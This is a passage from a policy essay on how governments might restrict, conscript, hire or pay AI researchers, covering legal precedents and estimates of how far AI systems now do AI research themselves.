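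The injunction lasted about six months. The government dropped the case after other newspapers published the same information, and the magazine printed the article in November, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit had dismissed the appeal on 1 October, so no higher court decided whether the born-secret doctrine is constitutional.

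A government that wanted to suppress an AI paper could cite the case, since the judge accepted that private people can be forbidden to publish what they worked out for themselves. But the case concerned a hydrogen bomb, and it would be much harder to show that a method for training models 20% more cheaply would cause immediate and irreparable harm, even if many such methods together might.

AI research also consists largely of computer code, and two encryption cases address whether code is speech. Until 1996 the State Department controlled most encryption software as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method and its source code, and sued after the department told him he needed a licence. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled 2–1 that the licensing system, by then run by the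 Commerce Department, was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course. The Commerce Department said he could export a printed book chapter containing code without a licence, but would need one for the same code in electronic form. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that the government may be able to regulate code more than ordinary writing, because code also makes a computer do something. The government would still have to show that the harm was real and that its rule would reduce it.

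Article VIII's ban on teaching would raise similar problems. The government's best precedent is probably *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law against training foreign terrorist organisations, even in peaceful skills such as petitioning the United Nations. But that law covers only help to listed groups, so it doesn't stop a professor from teaching the same skills to ordinary students.

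Signing the treaty would not remove these obstacles because, under the Supreme Court's main opinion in *Reid v. Covert* (1957), a treaty can't override the Constitution. Even without an outright ban, the government can refuse to fund open research, and courts enforce secrecy agreements with people who have had access to classified information.

### Stopping experiments

A ban on publishing would help a government keep methods from a rival, but it would not halt the research. A company could continue in secret, and might even prefer to. To halt the research, a government would have to ban the experiments themselves.

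American law protects experiments less than publication. The Supreme Court has never recognised a right to conduct experiments, and federal rules already restrict those on people and on dangerous pathogens. The legal scholar John Robertson argued in 1977 that the First Amendment should protect research because scientists can't report results they were not allowed to obtain. If courts accepted this, they might apply the test from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), which lets the government restrict expressive conduct if the restriction serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and goes no further than necessary.

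A ban on very large training runs would probably pass that test, because the government would be objecting to the resulting model, much as it might object to an unsafe reactor. A ban on small experiments is harder to defend, because they produce little except knowledge and the government would be trying to prevent people from gaining it. Speech and experiment are also unusually hard to separate in AI. *Junger* protects the code for a new training method when a researcher writes it down, but the researcher can turn that code into an experiment by running it on a laptop.

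A criminal ban would have to be clear as well. American courts strike down criminal laws so vague that ordinary people can't tell what they forbid. "Research that would significantly increase capabilities toward superintelligence" would be a poor definition of a crime, since researchers often don't know what a method will do until they have tried it. A list of banned techniques would be clearer, but it would miss techniques invented later.

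Scientists may accept limits more readily if they help to write them. At the Asilomar conference of 1975, biologists agreed on voluntary guidelines for research that combined DNA from different organisms. The guidelines ruled out some experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. But that community was small and had far less money at stake than today's AI companies. The biologists also expected to relax the limits as they learned more, and did so within a few years.

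### Scientific freedom outside the United States

Germany protects research more explicitly. Article 5(3) of its constitution guarantees freedom of research and teaching, which covers conducting experiments as well as publishing them. Parliament can limit that freedom only to protect something else of constitutional rank, such as human life or dignity. The standard is demanding, but laws can meet it. In 2010 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld strict rules on genetically modified crops despite the objection that they interfered with science. A German government would have a serious argument for banning AI research if it could show that the research endangered human life, but speculation about superintelligence might not be enough.

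In 2012 Dutch officials required the virologist Ron Fouchier to get an export licence before he sent *Science* a paper on how bird flu could become transmissible through the air between ferrets. He got the licence but challenged the requirement. A court sided with the government in 2013, and an appeals court set that ruling aside two years later without deciding whether the requirement was lawful.

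Article 47 of China's constitution also promises freedom of scientific research, but Chinese courts can't strike down a law for violating it. A research ban would therefore be much easier to adopt in China than in the United States. American negotiators might have to explain that their government could not legally stop a professor from publishing work that would send a Chinese professor to prison.

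Many countries already ban one line of research, human cloning. Germany's Embryo Protection Act of 1990 punishes it with up to five years in prison. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects scientific research in Article 13 and forbids reproductive human cloning in Article 3. No one is known to have produced a cloned baby.

The example of human cloning is only modest encouragement for an AI ban, because few people want to clone a human being, while companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI. Even for cloning, governments struggled to agree on what to ban. Nearly all opposed cloning babies, but they disagreed about cloning embryos for medical research. Negotiations on a binding United Nations treaty failed for this reason, and the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration in 2005 instead. The same dispute blocked a federal ban in the United States.

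Another case shows how much a small team can do in secret. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, but only after the girls were born. If a small AI team crossed a similar line and published its method, a prison sentence would come too late to stop others from using it.

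### Objections and replies

A research ban would put thousands of scientists under surveillance. Scher warns that officials could misuse his methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. The Chinese government, for example, would gain an internationally approved reason to question its AI experts about their work. Scher and colleagues argue that the alternative is worse, because superintelligence could give between one and ten people unrivalled power. They also propose safeguards, such as narrow legal powers and shared control by several countries. Their argument will persuade people who expect superintelligence soon, but anyone else would be accepting certain surveillance for a speculative benefit.

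The ban would also stop useful work. More efficient methods save electricity and let hospitals and schools that can't afford large models use good ones. Some of the research might make AI safer. Training models on human feedback, for example, began partly as safety research and then helped make ChatGPT a commercial success. It could easily have counted as a forbidden improvement under Article VIII.

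Barnett and Scher say one drawback of a halt is that AI's benefits would arrive more slowly. Scher and colleagues reply that people could keep using existing models. They hope the ban would do negligible damage outside AI, though they admit it might have to be "somewhat broad" within the field. According to MIRI, the draft treaty would also let officials approve particular training runs for safety or medical purposes. But safety researchers could not test their methods on models more capable than the treaty allows, which are the models that worry Scher and colleagues most.

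Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in 2023 that governments should regulate AI products and leave research alone. This works for most technologies. For example, a dangerous drug harms nobody while it stays in the laboratory. Barnett answers that a dangerous AI model is a threat as soon as it exists. A government that deleted such a model could not prove to a rival that no copies remained, because model weights are easy to copy.

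The most common objection is that rivals would ignore the ban. Scher and colleagues agree that a country acting alone would soon lose its lead, so they propose a treaty. They would deny chips to countries that stayed out, and use sanctions and visa bans against violators. As a last resort, Article XII would allow cyberattacks or military strikes on facilities developing superintelligence. Those threats are suited to a large data centre but are of little use against a dozen researchers whose location nobody knows.

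A successful ban would also make cheating more rewarding over time. Researchers who obeyed it would retire or forget what they knew, and universities would stop training their successors. After twenty years, a country that had kept even a small secret programme might have the only people who still knew how to build a frontier model. Inspectors from other countries might no longer be able to recognise one.

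## Conscripting, hiring and redirecting researchers

Governments can ban research, but they have also tried to direct what researchers work on by ordering them to work on particular projects, hiring them, or paying them to do something less dangerous. The US government can order companies around fairly easily, but it has very little power to give orders to their employees.

### What the Defense Production Act can compel

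Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the president could direct industry towards military needs. Title I gives the president two main powers: to make a company accept a government contract and perform it before its other orders, and to allocate "materials, services, and facilities" for national defence. According to the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*, the first power does not cover "contracts of employment", an exclusion that dates from the original Act. Officials can therefore order an AI company to serve the Pentagon before its other customers, but can't order its engineers to stay and do the work.

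The allocation power has no such exclusion, and Congress added the word "services" to it in 1991. A government lawyer could argue that a researcher's labour is a service the president may allocate, but the argument would be weak because Congress is unlikely to have protected employment contracts in one clause and exposed them in the next. Congress let the Act's title on settling labour disputes expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The Act still provides for a reserve of industry executives whom the government can call into service, but the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes it as a pool of volunteers.

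Most of these powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026. A draft stopgap budget law from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included an extension, and President Trump was still using the Act in October to boost fuel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026). GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026) reports that the stopgap law runs out on 11 December, so Congress may soon have to act again. A House bill would limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A president might then have to declare an emergency, which presidents often do, before using Title I on an AI company.

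### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

The government came close to testing Title I on an AI company in February 2026, when it tried to end Anthropic's ban on using its model Claude for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he might invoke the Act or declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026).

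Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that the legal answer depends on what the government demands. It might want Claude as it is, but without the restrictions in Anthropic's contract. The government could argue that this is the same product on different terms, while Anthropic could argue that it has never sold an unrestricted Claude. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording of the allocation power arguably favours the government.

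The government might also demand that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its safety restrictions. A retrained Claude looks much more like a new product, and companies can normally reject orders for things they don't supply. The demand might also violate the First Amendment by forcing Anthropic to express values it rejects.

Forced retraining is also where the exclusion of employment contracts would matter most. Anthropic could change a contract with a signature, but it would need engineers who know how to retrain a model, and those who objected could resign.

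Instead of invoking the Act, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two other laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority thought it reasonable to worry that a heavily restricted model might shut down during a military operation.

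Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. The government can evidently make refusal expensive, but no court has decided whether it can compel an AI company to cooperate, and officials did not try to compel Anthropic's staff. The government may not need a ruling because, as Rozenshtein notes, other leading AI companies had reportedly already agreed to the Pentagon's terms, at least for unclassified work.

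### Forced labour and the draft

The Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, which abolished slavery in 1865, also bans "involuntary servitude" except as punishment for a crime. In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that in effect made it a crime to take an advance on wages and then quit. An employee who breaks a contract may owe the employer money, but the government generally can't jail someone for leaving a civilian job.

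Military service is the main exception. The Supreme Court held in 1918 that a draft is not involuntary servitude. The government's power to draft people lapsed in 1973, so Congress would have to pass a new law. It would also need a new list of names, because the current registration system covers only men aged 18 to 25 and leaves out foreigners on temporary visas.

Congress has drafted members of a particular profession before, under a 1950 law that applied to doctors up to the age of 50. Stanley Orloff, a psychiatrist drafted under the law, declined to say whether he had been a Communist. The Army refused to make him an officer and assigned him to work as a laboratory technician, and in *Orloff v. Willoughby* (1953) the Supreme Court declined to intervene. As his case shows, a government that drafts specialists may not make good use of their skills.

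International rules also allow some compulsion. The Forced Labour Convention of 1930, a treaty of the International Labour Organization, defines forced labour as work that people do under threat of a penalty and have not volunteered for. It exempts compulsory military service, but only for "work of a purely military character", so a state could not use that exemption to make conscripts build a commercial language model. It also exempts work in emergencies that endanger the population, such as wars, floods and epidemics. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights has a similar exemption, and also lets states suspend its ban on forced labour, though not on slavery, in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation.

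A government might call a rival's progress towards AGI such an emergency. The exemptions seem a poor fit for a research race that could last for years, but judges have sometimes been lenient towards governments. Norway ordered a dentist named Iversen to work for a year in the far north, where dentists were scarce, and fined him when he left early. The European Commission of Human Rights rejected his complaint in 1963. Some members thought the shortage amounted to an emergency, while others stressed that the work was brief, properly paid and within his own profession. A one-year posting to a government AI laboratory would be similar to Iversen's in many ways.

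China has broader powers on paper. Its National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 allows the state, once it has ordered a mobilisation, to require defence service from most men aged 18 to 60 and most women aged 18 to 55.

Researchers can do good work under coercion. The aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev and his colleagues developed the Tu-2, a successful bomber, in one of the Soviet secret police's prison design bureaus. But their jailers could judge the work by whether the aircraft flew. Many AI experiments fail even when researchers do their best, so an official would struggle to tell whether they had been unlucky or were secretly holding back.

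### Why nationalising a company does not keep its staff

A government that nationalised an AI company would get its chips, models, code and contracts, but its employees could still leave. Most Americans work "at will", meaning they or their employer can end the job at any time, and California courts won't order someone to carry out a contract for personal services.

This distinction applied when the US government seized coal mines in the 1940s. In *United States v. United Mine Workers* (1947), the Supreme Court upheld a contempt finding against a union that went on strike while the government controlled the mines. But the wartime law on seizures explicitly left individual miners free to quit.

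AI researchers have more bargaining power than miners because they are harder to replace. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an early 2025 essay by a venture capitalist, argues that losing staff could be fatal to an AI company. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, with an offer of jobs at Microsoft, and he was back within days. The staff of a nationalised company would have similar offers unless the government took over every company at once, and some could go abroad.

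Nationalisation might even make it easier for researchers to leave. The Constitution requires the government to compensate owners, and employees own a good part of these companies. Someone who has received several million dollars, and can no longer hope for the share price to rise, has little financial reason to stay. The government could offer bonuses to keep people, but then it would be hiring them rather than commandeering them. It would also lose many foreign staff if it required security clearances.

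### Hiring, from Los Alamos to 2026

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, hired most of its scientists. Its laboratory at Los Alamos paid academics roughly what their universities had paid them. Many came because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first, or because physicists they admired asked them to. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left in late 1944 after learning that Germany had no serious bomb programme, but hardly any of his colleagues followed.

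The Army also used the draft to fill technical jobs, and by 1945 about 1,800 soldiers with scientific or technical skills were working at Los Alamos. One of them, the machinist David Greenglass, passed sketches of bomb parts to the Soviet Union. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, who had come willingly, also passed on secrets, so volunteers were not necessarily more loyal.

After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union competed for German experts. Under Operation Paperclip, the Americans hired about 1,600 German and Austrian specialists, including the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun, partly to keep them from the Soviets. American officials played down the Nazi past of some recruits. Von Braun had been an SS officer, and concentration camp prisoners had built his V-2 rockets.

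The Soviet Union relied more on force. In October 1946 its troops rounded up more than 2,000 German specialists and took them east with their families. Soviet officials kept the rocket engineers away from the main missile programme, learned what they could from them, and sent most of them home in the 1950s. Von Braun's team stayed in the United States and later built the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon. The use of force may not fully explain this difference, because the Americans had recruited the more senior engineers. But the Soviets never trusted the people they had abducted with their most important work, and a government that conscripted AI researchers might have the same problem.

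Paperclip could hire cheaply because German engineers in 1945 had few other offers. Governments today have to compete with some of the highest salaries in the world. In 2026 most US civil servants can't earn more than $197,200 a year. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. Brookings put the packages of standout researchers at $5 million a year or more, and in mid-2025 Meta reportedly offered a few people over $100 million.

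Governments mostly recruit people who will accept less money for a few years of public service. In December 2025 the US government launched the Tech Force to hire about 1,000 technologists, mostly early in their careers, for two years at salaries of roughly $150,000 to $200,000. In June 2025 the Army Reserve made four technology executives, including Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Andrew Bosworth of Meta, part-time lieutenant colonels. Britain's AI Security Institute has advertised technical jobs at up to £145,000 and attracted several researchers from frontier companies.

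These schemes can give a government people who understand AI well enough to inspect a company or judge its claims. They are far too small to build a frontier model or to hold back a company by hiring away its staff.

### Paying weapons scientists to do something else

After the Soviet Union collapsed, foreign governments could redirect Soviet weapons scientists cheaply because the scientists' own state had almost stopped paying them. State funding for Russian science fell by 75% between 1991 and 1994, according to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*. Some scientists were desperate. Igor Domaradskij, a former director of a biological weapons institute, wrote in his memoir that he offered his services to the Chinese embassy in March 1992, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology.

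The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia founded the International Science and Technology Center to give weapons researchers peaceful work. From 1994 it awarded grants for civilian research to teams that included at least some of them. By December 2007 it had funded 2,578 projects with 69,218 participants, at a cost of $785.2 million, according to *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment* (Gerber and Ball, 2008). That is about $11,300 per participant over 14 years.

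The State Department paid Deborah Ball, an analyst at an American weapons laboratory, and Theodore Gerber, a sociologist, to find out whether the grants worked. Between November 2002 and January 2003, a Russian polling company interviewed 602 physicists, chemists and biologists at 20 institutes. Half had received Western grants, 12% had applied without success, and 38% had never applied. Only 7.4% of the scientists contacted refused to take part.

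About 21% of the scientists said they would consider moving to North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq for work. The figure was 12% among those who had received Western grants and 25% among those who hadn't. Scientists with Western grants were also less willing to go than those who had only Russian ones, which suggests that contact with Western colleagues mattered as well as the money. Scientists who had done weapons research were no more or less willing than the others.

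If the grants caused the whole difference of 13 percentage points, they cost about $87,000 per scientist dissuaded, which would be cheap. But scientists who wanted to work with Western colleagues may have been less interested in Iran to begin with. The 25% figure also combines unsuccessful applicants with people who never applied, and the unsuccessful applicants alone would have been a better comparison.

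The survey also missed some of the people who mattered most. The nuclear ministry refused to let the interviewers into its institutes. Another 130 of the scientists originally selected were working abroad or far away, so the sample would have excluded anyone who had already gone to Iran. Ball and Gerber later surveyed 600 people at closed biological institutes, but the institutes insisted that their own employees conduct the interviews, which makes honest answers less likely.

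Saying one would consider moving is also very different from moving, and the feared exodus never happened. Grants could not stop Russian institutions from training Iranians in Russia, either. Parrish and Robinson (2000) describe one such programme, which the Russian government closed in 1998, at a technical university in St Petersburg.

The centre also depended on Russia's consent. Russia withdrew in 2015, and the centre moved its headquarters to Kazakhstan. By then, the United States had used the same approach in Iraq and Libya (The Diplomat, 2011).

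### What it would cost to pay AI researchers to stop

Scher and colleagues count about 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies. Offering them their current pay to do something else would cost a government about $10 billion a year. This assumes that each earns $2 million a year, made up of $1.5 million in shares, which is OpenAI's average and may not be typical, and $500,000 in cash, which is a guess. The table shows how much the total depends on these assumptions.

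| Who receives the money | Pay per person per year | Total per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 technical staff, cash salary only | $500,000 | $2.5 billion |
| 5,000 technical staff, salary and shares | $2 million | $10 billion |
| 5,000 technical staff, all at the rate for standout researchers | $5 million | $25 billion |
| 300 critical researchers | $5 million | $1.5 billion |

The central estimate of $10 billion is affordable for a large country. The Pentagon requested about three times as much for Defense Production Act programmes alone in its 2027 budget, according to the Congressional Research Service.

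The bigger problem is that the scheme probably wouldn't work alone. The Soviet scientists had lost their funding, whereas AI companies are still hiring. A company that lost its researchers would recruit others, and paying people $2 million a year not to do AI research would draw many new people into the field. Some researchers would also refuse the money because they think AGI will do enormous good, or because they want to be there when someone builds it.

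Payments make more sense alongside a research ban. Companies could not lawfully replace the researchers who left, and researchers would lose much of their current pay as their shares lost their value. The government could then offer much less than $2 million and still beat their other options. The payments would also give researchers a reason to support the ban, or at least not to join a secret project.

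### Researchers who leave by choice

Some researchers leave AI companies without any offer from a government. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was behaving responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left OpenAI by early October. Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026) quotes him calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026).

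Departures on this scale hardly slow research. If 50 of the 5,000 technical staff left and nobody replaced them, research effort would fall by 1%, and progress probably by less. The people most likely to follow Bengio's advice also tend to work on safety, so their leaving might reduce a company's caution more than its speed, because fewer employees would remain who might object to a dangerous decision or report it.

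On the other hand, people outside the companies pay attention when an insider gives up a very well-paid job. The Center for AI Safety describes a surge of public interest in AI risk after Coxon resigned. Insiders who resign and warn the public may do more to change policy than they could by arguing inside the company, though it is too early to tell.

Employees who protest together can change what their company does, but this may not stop the work they object to. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew its contract, but the Pentagon continued the programme with other companies.

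A government that wants researchers to feel free to leave could start by forbidding any company to threaten the shares they have already earned in order to stop them criticising it. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing such shares. The company dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. Since January 2026, California has protected some AI safety staff who report catastrophic risks, and a federal law could extend such protection to all technical staff, including those who have left.

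Foreign researchers need help with their visas too. Someone on an H-1B visa who resigns usually has at most 60 days to find a new employer, change status or leave the United States. Congress or the administration could extend that period for people who report a serious danger. Governments could also fund research posts outside the frontier companies, with enough computing power to do useful work, so that researchers who object to what their company is doing can leave without giving up AI research.

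## What changes when AI systems do the research

Exit bans, visa limits and payments to researchers are ways to control AI research through the people who do it. AI systems now do part of that research, and these measures don't apply to them. The controls become weaker as AI does more of the work and needs less human direction.

### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February (*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*). People still supervised this work. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. A consistent bias in those ratings could make the 26% figure too high or too low, but would not easily explain such a steep rise.

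Companies report much higher figures for code. Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). AI generates 75% of Google's new code, up from 25% in October 2024, and human developers then review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. But an engineer who tells an AI system exactly what to write is still leading the work, so AI can write nearly all of a company's code while leading only a quarter of its research.

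By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). This means that AI agents ran for a total of 24.8 hours for every eight hours that a person worked, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains. The figure measures only running time, so an agent that spends all day on a useless idea adds as much to it as one that spends the day making a discovery.

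OpenAI also reports that researchers hand over very little high-level planning to agents. When agents successfully completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, they needed at least one human intervention in more than half of cases.

Google DeepMind said in October that AI had not significantly sped up its progress. AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). These statements could both be true if AI's contribution grew during the autumn, or if AI kept progress at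 its usual pace while new ideas became harder to find.

### Whether progress is faster

The most thorough outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

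That conclusion rests partly on an index that combines results from many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

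METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers.

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have increased research labour by much more than a factor of two, because researchers still need chips to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that models improve through both better methods and more training compute. Doubling the overall pace would therefore require methods to improve two to three times as fast as before. If experiments and labour matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra thinks the current figure may be around ten, because each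 new improvement takes more work to find than the last.

Anthropic suggested that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it was then observing. Redwood Research's later *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that a fivefold increase in productivity would be enough.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes more of the acceleration to computing power. He argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. He uses a formula in which progress in methods is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. For methods to improve 2.5 times as fast, labour alone would have to rise about 5.3-fold, or about threefold if the company also doubled its research compute. Tadepalli estimates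 that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once he allows for such extra compute.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Tadepalli's argument is about compute for experiments, so this doesn't refute it. Governments can conclude that chips have become more important without settling the dispute, because AI labour runs on chips too.

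### Counting AI as labour

The formula used earlier to compare the loss of chips with the loss of researchers counted only people as labour. With equal weights and an elasticity of 1, it can include AI as follows:

Y = K^0.5 × (H + A)^0.5

Y is research output, K is the compute used for experiments, H is human labour and A is AI labour. AI systems run on chips, so a government that halves a company's chips halves both K and A.

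Without AI, halving either input reduces output to the square root of 0.5, or 71% of its original level. If AI supplies a quarter of the labour, H is 0.75 and A is 0.25. If the company then loses half of its people, total labour falls to 0.625 and output to 79%. If it instead loses half of its chips, K falls to 0.5 and A also halves, which reduces total labour to 0.875. Output falls to the square root of 0.5 × 0.875, or 66%.

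| Where the labour comes from | Output if people are halved | Output if chips are halved |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 71% | 71% |
| One quarter AI | 79% | 66% |
| Three quarters AI | 94% | 56% |
| Three quarters AI, but every AI system needs a human supervisor | 71% | 56% |

When AI supplies three quarters of the labour, a small percentage cut in chips reduces output seven times as much as the same percentage cut in people. A company that had divided its chips efficiently before the cut could recover at most about two percentage points of output by moving the remaining chips between experiments and AI labour.

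The companies' own figures can't be matched directly to these rows, because neither company was measuring what the formula calls labour. Anthropic's 26% is close to a quarter, but it leaves out the help Claude gives on projects that people lead. OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday would put AI's share at 76%, but this assumes that an hour of an agent's time is worth an hour of a researcher's.

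The middle rows also assume that AI can replace people, which may be wrong. Cotra compares the effect of AI to letting each researcher live through ten days for every day that passes outside. If AI multiplies what each person can do in this way, a company that loses half its people could lose half its labour, however much AI it has. The last row shows an extreme case in which the staff already supervise as many AI systems as they can. People then matter as much as they did without AI, and chips matter even more.

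The result would also change if a few people had judgement that nobody could replace. Suppose 20 of a company's 2,000 researchers choose which ideas to pursue. Losing them would reduce the headcount by only 1%, but it might do more harm than losing half of the others. The formula can't show this because it treats all researchers as alike.

There is some evidence that AI research still needs people for a skill that AI lacks. Anthropic calls this skill "research taste", meaning the judgement to decide which problems are worth solving, and HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* describes it as the one gap that keeps people involved. The gap may be closing. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according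 to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, but choosing the next step is easier than choosing what to work on for the next year.

The model also assumes that each chip always supplies the same amount of AI labour. If better methods made the number of AI researchers a chip can run triple every year, a company that lost half its chips would regain its earlier amount of AI labour within months, though it would still have less compute for experiments.

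### Chips as research labour

If AI does most of the research, an exit ban keeps less research capacity in the country. In the example where AI supplies three quarters of the labour, a country that lost half its researchers would lose only 6% of its output. An exit ban could still protect secrets, because a departing researcher may know which experiments worked even if AI systems ran them.

For the same reason, visa limits would do less damage and a government would gain less from recruiting foreign talent. Access to the best models might matter more than where researchers live. An engineer in Toronto with a frontier model could be more productive than an equally good engineer in San Francisco without one. An order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026, which at first also covered the company's foreign staff, would then be a powerful control on people as well as on technology.

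If AI systems do the research, chip controls would limit a rival's workforce as well as its experiments. At OpenAI, the median researcher, ranked by agent use, already uses more than $600 of AI a day at the prices the company charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile uses more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that comes to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million respectively. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower, but each of the heaviest users' AI may already cost about as much as many of the researchers are paid.

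A government could track this shift through company accounts. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes reporting the share of research spending that goes to capital, including chips, rather than to people. A rising share would suggest that controls on chips were becoming more effective relative to controls on staff, but it would also rise if chips became more expensive.

AI labour may also make smuggled chips more useful. Scattered chips can't train a frontier model, but copies of a finished model can run in separate buildings and work on different research problems. A Chinese company that can't assemble a frontier training cluster could still use scattered chips to run AI researchers, though it would need a big cluster to test their most promising ideas at scale.

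### Stolen weights

Someone who steals a model's weights already gets a product that was expensive to develop. If the model can do research, the thief also gets a research team. Hiring 500 experienced researchers away from a competitor would take months and attract attention, but a thief could copy the weights in a few hours and run as many copies as the available chips allow.

A thief who stole a model that can do AI research would still lack some of what the original company has, including its data, its internal software and the people who know how to use the model well. The stolen model would also go out of date, because at the pace METR estimates for Anthropic, the original developer would make as much progress in one year as it used to make in two. But the thief could use the stolen model to build a better one, which was not possible when models could only answer customers' questions.

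When AI systems do the research, the case for both securing model weights and limiting rivals' chips is stronger. Someone who steals a model's weights but has a tenth of the company's chips can run only about a tenth as many AI researchers, and has less compute for their experiments. A company that publishes the weights of a model that can do research gives everyone the same AI researchers.

Even tacit knowledge may become easier to steal. AI agents do a lot of their work in text and code, which companies can store. A spy who copied a year of those records might learn which approaches had failed and why, without recruiting anyone.

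### Rules for running models

Most proposed limits on compute apply to training. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, for example, a cluster with cables too slow for training could still run many AI systems that do AI research. Inspectors would have to determine whether the models were answering customers' questions or designing better training methods, which would be hard to tell because both kinds of work produce text and code.

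The treaty lets inspectors check how declared chips are used, and its research ban could apply to work done by AI. But its checks on research rely heavily on interviews, whistleblowers and tracking where experts work. A secret project that used mostly AI labour would employ fewer people who might report it. Inspectors would instead need access to the AI systems' records and a way to confirm that those records were complete.

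Rules that apply when a company releases a model, such as the voluntary scheme in the US executive order of June 2026, have a similar gap. Peter Wildeford, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), points out that companies have unreleased models that are more capable than their public ones. Such a model could spend months helping to build its successor before any official saw it. To close this gap, a government would have to require companies to report on the models they use internally.

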